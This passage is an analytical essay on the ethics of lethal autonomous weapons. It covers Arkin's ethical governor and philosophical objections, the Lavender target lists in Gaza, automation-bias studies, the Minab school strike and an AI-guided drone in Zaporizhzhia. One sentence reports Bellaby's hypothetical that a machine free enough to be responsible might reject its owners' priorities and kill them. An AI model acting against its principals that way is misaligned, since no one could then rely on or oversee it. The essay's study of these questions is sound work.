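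Sharkey's remark about sensors is dated, since software can now identify and track many kinds of objects in video. That helps to tell a rifle from an umbrella, but much less to tell a fighter from a man who carries a rifle for honor. Narrowing the mission is therefore the more convincing part of Arkin's answer, and Sparrow largely accepts it. He thinks robots may identify military targets reliably, perhaps more reliably than people can, in combat against aircraft, ships, tanks and artillery within a defined area. Recognizing a disabled enemy would remain difficult there too.

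This answer weakens Arkin's argument, however. The survey he uses to show how badly soldiers behave comes from the counterinsurgency in Iraq, the kind of war from which he would exclude the robots. The robots would be safest to use where there are few civilians to mistreat. Clearing rooms is also an odd choice for his list, because a room may hold a family or a fighter trying to surrender.

Other researchers have since tried similar software on easier problems. Arkin's UNODA chapter describes a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School that keeps robot submarines out of forbidden areas, and a layer of ethical rules that researchers in Bristol tested on two small humanoid robots. Arkin's own group adapted the governor for a robot that steps in when the relationship between a patient with early Parkinson's disease and a caregiver deteriorates. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*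 (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) also mentions care for the elderly as a field that needs such controls. The boundaries of a forbidden area at sea are easy to load beforehand, so success at avoiding one is little evidence that software could recognize a wounded soldier. In 2017 Arkin thought battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away".

Writers also disagree about how good a robot would have to be. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* endorses Arkin's benchmark, the average soldier. Sparrow objects that soldiers who negligently kill two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse themselves by pointing out that others kill three. He thinks perfection may be the right standard, because each civilian has a claim not to die through negligence. In his view, Arkin's benchmark makes sense only if the number of deaths is all that counts. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and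 Robots' Killings*, try to avoid that assumption by defending such weapons within just war theory, the traditional account of when and how people may fight, which doesn't simply add up lives.

### Judgment that no rulebook contains

According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser complain that most objections to autonomous weapons rest on the shortcomings of present technology and would disappear if engineers solved every problem of sensing. The three look for objections that would remain.

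One objection concerns moral judgment. According to Purves and his colleagues, no finite set of rules captures what a morally sensitive person would do in every situation. Even a sound rule has exceptions, and noticing them takes judgment. They point out that philosophers who otherwise disagree accept this, including John Stuart Mill, who thought that we can't write rules of conduct that need no exceptions. If computers can only apply rules, they will lack the judgment that decisions about killing require.

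Sparrow similarly argues that the governor treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority, when ethics depends on understanding what an action means. Killing someone intentionally is murder unless, for example, it happens between combatants in an armed conflict or in self-defense. To apply these exceptions, a machine would have to understand concepts such as intention, legitimacy and justice. In 2016 Sparrow thought this was probably beyond any computer without human-level general intelligence.

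Arkin's best reply is that a military robot doesn't need a complete morality. States have already written down the laws of war, and soldiers learn them as rules, so a robot that followed them on a narrow mission would do well enough. But the written law leaves much to judgment. Arkin acknowledges in his UNODA chapter that ethical rules are usually abstract, vary in meaning with the context and often conflict. The law forbids "excessive" civilian harm without saying how much is excessive, so the prototype used hypothetical values.

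Machine learning offers another way around the objection. A program that learns from examples, as today's language models do, does not need a programmer to list the exceptions, so it is no longer accurate to describe computers as mere rule-followers. Bellaby agrees that learning spares programmers from having to foresee every situation, as they would with explicit rules. But he describes a trained system's response to an unfamiliar case as a best guess, which becomes less dependable the less the case resembles the examples. Training data can also carry the prejudices of the people who produced it while appearing neutral.

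The objection about rules is therefore stronger against Arkin's design than against machines in general. But people can inspect his design, which they usually can't do with a learned judgment. When the governor blocks an attack, an operator can read which prohibition was responsible, and a lawyer can correct that prohibition before the next mission. A trained model may handle unusual cases better, but nobody may be able to say why it fired. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* accepts that military robots will inevitably make some mistakes, and concludes that useful ones should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. Responding to blame might improve a robot's later conduct, but only after someone has suffered from its first mistake.

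### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make another argument, which would apply even if a weapon made moral decisions as well as a person does. They think it matters why someone kills as well as whom. A racist soldier might enlist in order to kill people he hates, yet obey every order and shoot only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, even though they could not fault his conduct. They would feel much the same about a sociopath who followed the rules without caring about anyone's life. A robot resembles the sociopath because it does not act for moral reasons. It also lacks right intentions, which are a long-standing requirement of just war theory.

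The authors don't treat this as an absolute bar. They say other considerations could outweigh it, for instance if robots made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept an awkward consequence. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, while a smarter mine might recognize a child and not explode. On their account, the smarter mine is open to an objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary one, because it chooses whom to kill and does so without the right reasons. They would still count it as an improvement in protecting civilians.

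*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) replies that the argument of Purves and his colleagues compares robots with ideal soldiers. Real soldiers will probably act for good reasons, but some will act out of hatred or revenge. The paper argues that it is better to send a machine that can't act for a bad reason than a person who might. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper in the journal Res Publica, also disputes the argument.

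The comparison with real soldiers is persuasive about motives, since an army can rarely verify why each soldier fires, and a civilian gains little from the good intentions of the person who shot at them. But the capacity to act for reasons is also useful in practice, because it lets a soldier refuse an order whose wrongness nobody foresaw, while the governor can refuse an unlawful order only if a programmer has listed the relevant prohibition. The value of this capacity depends on how often soldiers do refuse, and Arkin's survey gives little reason for confidence that they often do.

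### Dignity and respect

A third group of objections concerns the person being attacked, who may be a lawful target. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that a machine treats a human being as data to process and leaves that person nobody to appeal to for mercy. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that people have a moral and legal duty not to give unsupervised machines the authority to kill. In Davey's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (2016), Asaro contrasts weapons with driverless cars, whose makers are trying to prevent harm. He thinks that anyone who uses a weapon has a special burden to make sure its use is legitimate, because they intend harm. He also thinks the weapon must leave people able to exercise their moral agency.

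Sparrow bases the idea on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must treat the other "as a subject". A soldier who asks whether someone is a fighter or a civilian acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked. If a robot chooses the target, Sparrow says, in a sense nobody decides whether that particular person should live.

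He then raises a serious difficulty for his own argument. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away usually doesn't know who is there, and a landmine kills whoever triggers it. If the officer can still respect the people the missile kills, it is hard to see why a commander who launches a robot can't. Frightened soldiers are also a problem for the argument. A soldier who fires in panic at a shape in a doorway hasn't considered anyone's humanity, and the person there has no more chance to plead than they would with a robot.

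*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) uses such cases to reply. It holds that an attack in a just war shows basic respect if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from noncombatants, doesn't target noncombatants and minimizes incidental harm to them. A robot would meet this standard by acting as a responsible combatant would, regardless of what did or didn't happen inside it. The paper leaves open whether robots can do so. Its standard makes dignity a matter of conduct, a view Heyns and Asaro reject.

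Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a person or a machine kills a soldier, and ask whether the usual worries apply equally to long-distance weapons guided by humans. They argue that the difference lies in an implicit bargain between soldiers, who each give up the right not to be attacked by the other. In their view, soldiers give up this right only to other humans, who can understand the value of a life. This would explain why a missile with a human operator is acceptable and a robot isn't. But it is doubtful that conscripts have agreed to such a bargain.

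Sparrow instead accepts that many robots may be mere tools, but argues that using them to kill people expresses contempt. Most people consider mutilating a corpse a war crime because it is disrespectful, even though it causes no suffering. Disrespect depends partly on shared custom, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. He interprets this hostility as a feeling that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. He admits that an argument from custom is weaker than many critics would like, but thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

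The admission matters because customs change. If people came to see robots as the more careful way to fight, Sparrow's argument would lose its force, but civilians would still have a claim not to be shot by mistake. The argument from dignity does add something to the argument from accuracy, because it applies even to enemy fighters whom the law allows soldiers to kill. But those who rely on it must explain which human acts are respectful enough. If respect requires a person to consider the individual target, then hurriedly approving a list of names would be as disrespectful as using a robot.

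### Overrides, records and blame

Arkin always intended the governor to work with people. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a prototype "responsibility advisor" for questions of responsibility before a mission, and examines what would follow if operators could override the system. Arkin's 2015 article also calls for human overrides during the mission. Sparrow sees two problems with relying on overrides. A robot that waits for a person loses much of its speed and its ability to work without a radio link, two of the main reasons for building it. And if the robot asks for help only in morally difficult cases, it must first recognize that a case is difficult, which may take as much judgment as resolving it. An operator who could watch every attack would solve only the second problem.

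The governor would leave a useful record because it attaches a readable explanation to each rule and reports which rules block an attack. The record would be less informative after a wrongful attack that no rule blocked. If the perception software had listed a farmer as a combatant, the strike would appear lawful in the log. Investigators would also need the original images and the certainty threshold to discover the error.

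Arkin holds that a human must always be responsible for a robot's actions, and that scientists, manufacturers, policymakers, commanders and soldiers should all be accountable for violations. Bellaby tries to assign blame more exactly by asking whether each person had a duty of care, whether they knew or should have known what might happen, and how much they contributed to it. One person's share doesn't reduce anyone else's. By these tests, a conscientious programmer bears some responsibility, though usually not much. The soldier who presses the launch button bears hardly any, having almost no influence on what the weapon does. Commanders and senior policymakers bear the most, since they decide whether to use such weapons, against whom and within what limits.

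Bellaby also assigns responsibility for the rules. Someone has to decide which moral theory the software follows and how it ranks competing goods, and different theories permit different killings. The ranking that allowed the bomb near the taxi was one such decision. An officer who launched the drone would still have to answer for the deaths, even if they hadn't chosen the ranking or didn't understand it. Asaro fears that officers in that position will feel less responsible as the weapons become harder to predict, and notes that victims would have no real legal recourse.

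Giving the machine enough freedom to be responsible for its own actions would not solve the problem. Bellaby argues that such a machine could also reject the assumption that its own side's lives matter more. It might conclude that killing its owners would do the least harm, so no army could rely on it.

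## Lavender: target lists drawn up by software and approved by people

Arkin designed his governor to stop a robot from attacking without good reason. Israeli officers who served in the Gaza war have described nearly the opposite arrangement, in which software called Lavender proposed people to kill and humans were left to object. Lavender does not fire weapons, and a person has to approve each target, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The dispute is over how much the approvers knew about the people on the list and how long they spent finding out.

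### What six officers described

Most of the public account comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that the Israeli magazine +972 published with its sister publication Local Call. Reporters interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023.

According to the officers, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find characteristics they shared. The software then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for those characteristics and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book, which the magazine attributes to the commander of the intelligence unit 8200, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of incriminating characteristics include being in a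 WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

People chose the score above which someone became a potential target. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the list peaked at 37,000 names but grew and shrank as officers changed the cutoff. On days when targets ran short, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold."

About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He felt he had "zero added value as a human". B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, which checking the target's sex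 could not reveal.

Other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. Sometimes the bomb fell after he had left, because nobody had checked that he was still there. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. B. said that the limit later fell to five and then rose again. For strikes on some senior commanders, it was more than 100. By comparison, an American general said in 2021 that during the war against the Islamic State he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

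The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. The sweeping approval reportedly came two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people Lavender marked, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

### The denial and the later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement published in full by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. According to the IDF, analysts must verify every target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike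 instead of applying a fixed number.

The denial that any such prediction takes place is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The head of Unit 8200's AI center described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, and said that his unit set the threshold and that people made the final decisions. Footage of the lecture, obtained by +972 Magazine, is good evidence that Israel had a scoring tool by 2021, but it doesn't show how carefully officers checked names in the autumn of 2023.

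Reports conflict on how long operators had to decide on a strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider it "likely incorrect" that they had only seconds, and cite a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the reported 20 seconds may describe one officer's practice or one stage of a longer process, but commanders would still have decided how many errors to tolerate.

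Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza, including Lavender and Where's Daddy?, and found that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations. Its summary, *Gaza*, adds that phone location data is too inaccurate to inform military decisions, especially after heavy damage to the communications network. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense institute RUSI, concludes that Israel seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also cautions that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems.

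### The arithmetic of an approval queue

If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people. That error rate is somewhat uncertain because it came from a small sample. If staff checked 300 names, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 13%, which would mean Lavender had wrongly marked roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

To mark 3,700 people wrongly out of some 2.3 million, the software has to be wrong about only one civilian in 600.

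The next table shows how long it would take to check all 37,000 names. The last column divides that time by the 3,700 errors to give the average checking time needed to find one wrongly marked person, if the checks caught every error.

| Time per name | Total hours | Days for 50 analysts working 8 hours a day | Work per wrongly marked person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.5 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
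| 10 minutes | 6,167 | 15 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 93 | 10 hours |
| 8 hours | 296,000 | 740 | 80 hours |

At 20 seconds a name, 50 people could get through the whole list in a morning. At an hour a name, they would need three months, but 500 analysts could finish in just over nine days. Ten hours of work is well worth doing to spare a wrongly marked man and the family asleep in his house. A shortage of analysts is therefore a reason to attack fewer people rather than spend less time checking each one.

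These figures also help test the two accounts, which *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) tries to reconcile. Both could be partly true if analysts used the list only as a starting point, but independently checking so many people would have taken thousands of hours. The IDF could support its account by publishing the number of analysts, the number of names they reviewed and the number they rejected.

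Checking that each target was a man would have caught only some of the errors. If half of the wrongly marked people had been women, the check would have removed 1,850 names and left 1,850 men wrongly marked.

The 10% figure may also be too low. Staff measured it on a sample of the names that were above the bar at the time, and lowering the bar adds people with weaker evidence against them. Suppose 10% of the 20,000 names above the first bar are wrong, and 30% of the next 17,000. The list then contains 7,100 errors among 37,000 names, an error rate of 19%.

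According to +972 Magazine, the sample check counted Lavender's selections as correct if the people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. One source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included civil defense workers. The laws of war generally protect such workers as civilians, so software that learned to find people like them could score well on affiliation and still select people it would be unlawful to attack.

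### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Approval helps only if the approver notices errors. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw eight photographs marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify individual targets from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a second opinion, and participants could change their minds. The researchers warned them that the robot could be wrong but did not tell them that its advice was random.

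The two experiments had 135 and 423 participants, according to the Houston Herald, and The Engineer reports that the advice swayed two-thirds of them. Participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%, no better than chance, according to UC Merced's *Study*, an account from Holbrook's university. Participants had seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and in interviews they seemed to have taken the task seriously. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and making it look more human increased trust only modestly.

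These were ordinary volunteers working from fleeting memories, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the robot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people evidence they could check. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each participant did five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these, after answering, they received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

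Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that people with the least background in AI switched in response to AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. People's confidence in their own skill also affected how often they switched. Those who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time on AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

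Switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Kahn and her colleagues separated good switches from bad ones in a later study. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They analyzed the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer by looking carefully.

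Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. For only the trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials, so the cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice.

This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence about officers approving targets in a war. Participants in all these experiments formed their own judgment before they received the machine's advice, whereas a Lavender approver, as B. described the job, began with the machine's answer and had no independent judgment to defend. The AI in the aircraft studies was also wrong as often as it was right. Kahn and her colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation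 was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. B.'s account fits that pattern. He said officers checked Lavender's output more closely at first and stopped when it mostly turned out to be right.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, gave participants advice on military moral dilemmas from a robot or a human. Many doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and nobody in the robot group reported following its advice blindly. These findings can be reconciled with Holbrook's results if people distrust a machine about ethics but still trust it about facts. An approver who would never ask software whether killing a man is right might still readily believe it when it marks him as a militant.

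### What reduces the bias

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes is not enough, since Holbrook's participants had been warned. The peak in Horowitz and Kahn's results suggests that a little knowledge of AI may even make the problem worse. Explanations can help people question a result, but Kahn and her colleagues caution that simplistic or mentally demanding ones may increase misplaced trust.

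Enthusiasm for AI is another possible risk. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with a positive view of AI seemed easier to mislead. The West Point cadets complicate this finding, because they were more excited about AI than the civilians were but also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Knowing where an AI tool fails may protect people from being misled by it better than disliking AI does.

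Training is a promising remedy, and CSET recommends it along with better design and procedures. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% of the time when it was still undergoing tests. Civilians barely distinguished between the two. But the researchers can't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The civilians took the survey three years earlier, and the cadets had done much better in the practice rounds, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

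The best-supported design makes people verify a result for themselves. But no design or training will help if commanders order staff to accept the software's output. Kahn and her colleagues point out that errors would then come from the organization, not from an individual operator's bias. +972 Magazine's sources said that the army asked them to treat Lavender's decision essentially as an order. If so, the officers were following instructions when they approved targets quickly, and their approvals are poor evidence of automation bias.

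### Minab: an old label on a school

A check can also fail because everyone is looking at the same outdated record. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 165 civilians died, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) showed that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But people briefed on a preliminary US military investigation told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target when it passed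 the data to US Central Command. A US official told the Washington Post that an intelligence error was probably the cause, according to an article republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Some people had noticed that the data was old. An intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. CNN reported in July that US personnel had disregarded warnings about old entries in the target database, according to Σγούρδου (2026) in HuffPost Greece. Another reviewer would probably have accepted the label too, unless they had compared new satellite photographs with old ones, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

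No published official finding shows that AI selected the school. American forces did use the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines radar, satellite and other data. It also matches targets with units and weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is one every 86 seconds, but planners can prepare targets long before a war, so the pace doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school.

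Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that in September Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staffing cuts. The two accounts may be compatible, since people could have left an old, false label in the database and then relied on fast software instead of looking for such errors. But the label is much better established than any contribution from AI.

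### What an approver has to see

An approver who sees only a score of 85 out of 100 has almost nothing to check. The approver needs the evidence behind the score, such as the phone, messages or images that raised it. An officer who knew that a man's score depended on a single phone could ask who was using that phone now. Comparing the caller's voice with recordings of the suspect might reveal that the suspect's brother was using it, which B.'s check on the caller's sex would miss.

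Every piece of evidence also needs a date. If a share c of records becomes false in each period, a record that was right at the start has a probability of (1 − c)ᵗ of still being right after t periods. Suppose that 5% of phones change hands each week. If a phone had a 90% chance of belonging to a militant when an officer marked it, the chance that he still has it four weeks later is

0.9 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.73.

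With a decision threshold of 0.9, the month-old record is no longer good enough. Buildings change more slowly, but if 2% of sites change their use each year, about 18% of ten-year-old labels will be wrong, or about 180 in a list of 1,000. A planner could require a new image whenever a label passed a certain age. At Minab, an image from any recent year would have shown the playground.

The approver should also know how uncertain the machine's assessment of each case is, because its accuracy in some cases can be dangerously below average. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Similarly, the chance that a man who scores just above Lavender's threshold is a civilian is probably higher than the 10% average.

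Evidence against the target should be as easy to find as evidence for it. The analyst's note about Minab was useless because it was in a system that the people planning the strike didn't see. Approvers could also record their own identification of the target before seeing the score, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. This would take longer, but they could then compare their judgment with the machine's.

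Finally, an approver needs time to investigate doubts and the authority to reject a target. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." An officer under that pressure may treat each rejection as a failure. A safer rule would drop any target that nobody had positively verified by the deadline, unless waiting would put other lives in immediate danger. A junior militant asleep at home rarely poses such a danger. The army largely chose the pace of Lavender's queue, whereas the Patriot crews had about a minute because they believed a missile was approaching.

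An army could measure how often its approvers catch mistakes by adding names it knows to be wrong to the queue, with safeguards to prevent a strike on them. If the approvers passed 95 of 100 such names, their review would provide very little protection against the software's errors. The results would also be a more useful record than a log showing that somebody pressed "approve".

### Who answers for the list

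Blaming the approver makes little sense if commanders withheld the evidence or allowed only seconds to examine it. According to +972 Magazine, identifiable people set the score that made someone a target, dropped the requirement to examine the intelligence and fixed the number of civilians a strike could kill. They knew about the 10% error rate beforehand, so they could be held responsible for the wrongful deaths. People far down the chain of command also made some important choices. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

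The public can't yet judge who was responsible for the Minab strike. The United States opened a formal investigation in March. By July the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), and lawmakers were demanding the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A full account would have to establish who last confirmed the label, who received the warnings about old data and who decided that the list was ready to use.

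## The Zaporizhzhia drone of July 2026: a strike with no link to an operator

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone with no link to an operator flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. Nobody could call it back, whereas the officers who worked from Lavender's lists could at least have rejected a name. The drone hit a wall near the station and exploded, killing a student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

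On August 24 The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Kramer's article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

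### From launch to impact

The drone was a version of the Molniya, a winged aircraft about as simple as a model airplane. Ukrainian officials believe that it works in three stages:

1. Before launch, people choose a destination, in this case a particular gas station, and load images of the terrain on the way.
2. In flight, an onboard computer compares the camera's view with those images to keep the drone on course.
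3. Near the destination, the software looks for a kind of object it has learned to recognize, most likely a propane tank, and steers into it.

On July 6 the drone failed to maneuver around a building near the station, according to The Insider, and exploded there before reaching a tank. Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii died because they were close to the building. Nothing suggests that the software selected any of them.

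Both armies already had drones that use AI for the "last mile", in which a pilot picks the target and the software keeps tracking it if the radio signal fails. In the new Molniya, the software also picks the target. This has obvious military advantages, because pilots have become prime targets and the drone has no radio link to jam.

The lack of a radio link also deprives the people below of a warning, because many Ukrainians rely on detectors that pick up a drone's radio signals. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert advising Ukraine's defense minister, wrote that Russia had begun using AI Molniyas in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia and that a detector "no longer saves you", according to *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026). After launch, only Ukrainian air defense crews could have stopped the drone, by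 spotting it and shooting it down. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported their first confirmed success against this version on July 9, three days after the strike.

### What the wreckage shows and what officials infer

The report that AI guided the drone combines physical evidence with interpretation.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
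| No pilot was steering by radio | The drones had no antennas, and the group of about six that included this one sent no signals | A pilot using a fiber-optic cable, or preset coordinates, would also explain the silence |
| The drones carried a computer able to run AI | Reporters photographed modules in two recovered drones, and Nvidia identified them as its Jetson Orin | The same module could do nothing more than navigate |
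| The drones followed landmarks | Officials found terrain images in unencrypted memory | How old the images were |
| The software could select a target | Officials say the code showed which objects it had learned to attack | The reading of the code comes from one side in the war |
| The drone was heading for propane tanks | Officials infer this from the code and the destination | Whether the software had found a tank before the crash |

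The photographed drones had not exploded, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, likewise says the data came from drones that failed to explode. Kramer's article attributes the unencrypted chip to "the Zaporizhzhia attack" but does not specify which aircraft held it. Officials may therefore be inferring much of what they believe about the fatal drone from its resemblance to others.

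The resemblance is still good evidence. Before July 6, investigators had found a Molniya with a camera and computer but no antenna, and Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, considers the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. It seems likely that the fatal drone could select its own target, but much less certain that it did. If it crashed while still navigating, the software contributed to three deaths without selecting a target, as a cruise missile's software might if the missile hit an apartment block on its way elsewhere.

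The people who studied the drones also describe them differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defenses, told Kramer that machines "are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kushnikov's description fits the evidence better, because people chose the gas station and taught the software what to look for there.

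### What the drone could know

The drone's only reported sensor was a camera. People had loaded a destination, images of the terrain and software that recognized certain objects. The camera may well have captured people near the station, but the officials' account covers only what the software was trained to attack. It doesn't establish whether the software could also recognize a person, or whether it would have turned the drone away if it had.

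A better camera would not have supplied most of the missing facts. People could have been sheltering behind the wall or inside the station's shop. The station might have been closed, or it might have been supplying army trucks, which could have made its fuel a military objective, and a propane tank would look the same in either case. Commanders would have needed to establish these facts before launch, and nobody could send the drone a correction if they changed afterward.

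If the station served only civilians, destroying it had no lawful benefit, so B is zero and the decision threshold, C / (B + C), equals 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the attack would have been wrong even if the software had been certain that it had found a propane tank. Air defense officials in Zaporizhzhia say that Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at gas pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centers. They don't know why Russia chose these targets. If the officials are right about the gas stations, the people who planned the tests chose to target them, which is a worse problem than any recognition error.

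Some experts defend onboard AI because an artillery shell can't detect what it is about to hit. A drone that can examine its target might call off an attack, as Devitt's imagined missile does when a child appears. But a camera protects bystanders only if engineers program the software to hold back when they are at risk. The Molniya apparently used its camera to find the station and hit it more precisely.

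A pilot would not necessarily have spared anyone either. In 2025 the United Nations commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone operators in and around Kherson, who could see their victims on video, had deliberately attacked civilians. A pilot controlling the Zaporizhzhia drone could have noticed the wall and the people near it, but this would have helped only if the pilot had wanted to avoid them and had orders that allowed it.

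### Kyiv: what the software does when it loses its way

Five months later, on December 2, Beskrestnov said that Ukraine's jamming of navigation signals had forced Russian drones over Kyiv to select targets with onboard systems, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). According to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, he explained that the standard program keeps a jammed drone searching for a target as long as it has fuel, while another program makes it strike wherever it is.

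On December 3 a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping center in a residential district, killing at least four people, and another killed one person in an apartment building. Nobody has published evidence of which program either drone was running or whether jamming had affected it. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports Beskrestnov's view that electronic warfare can't bring down or redirect these drones, and that all the missiles that work against them come from abroad.

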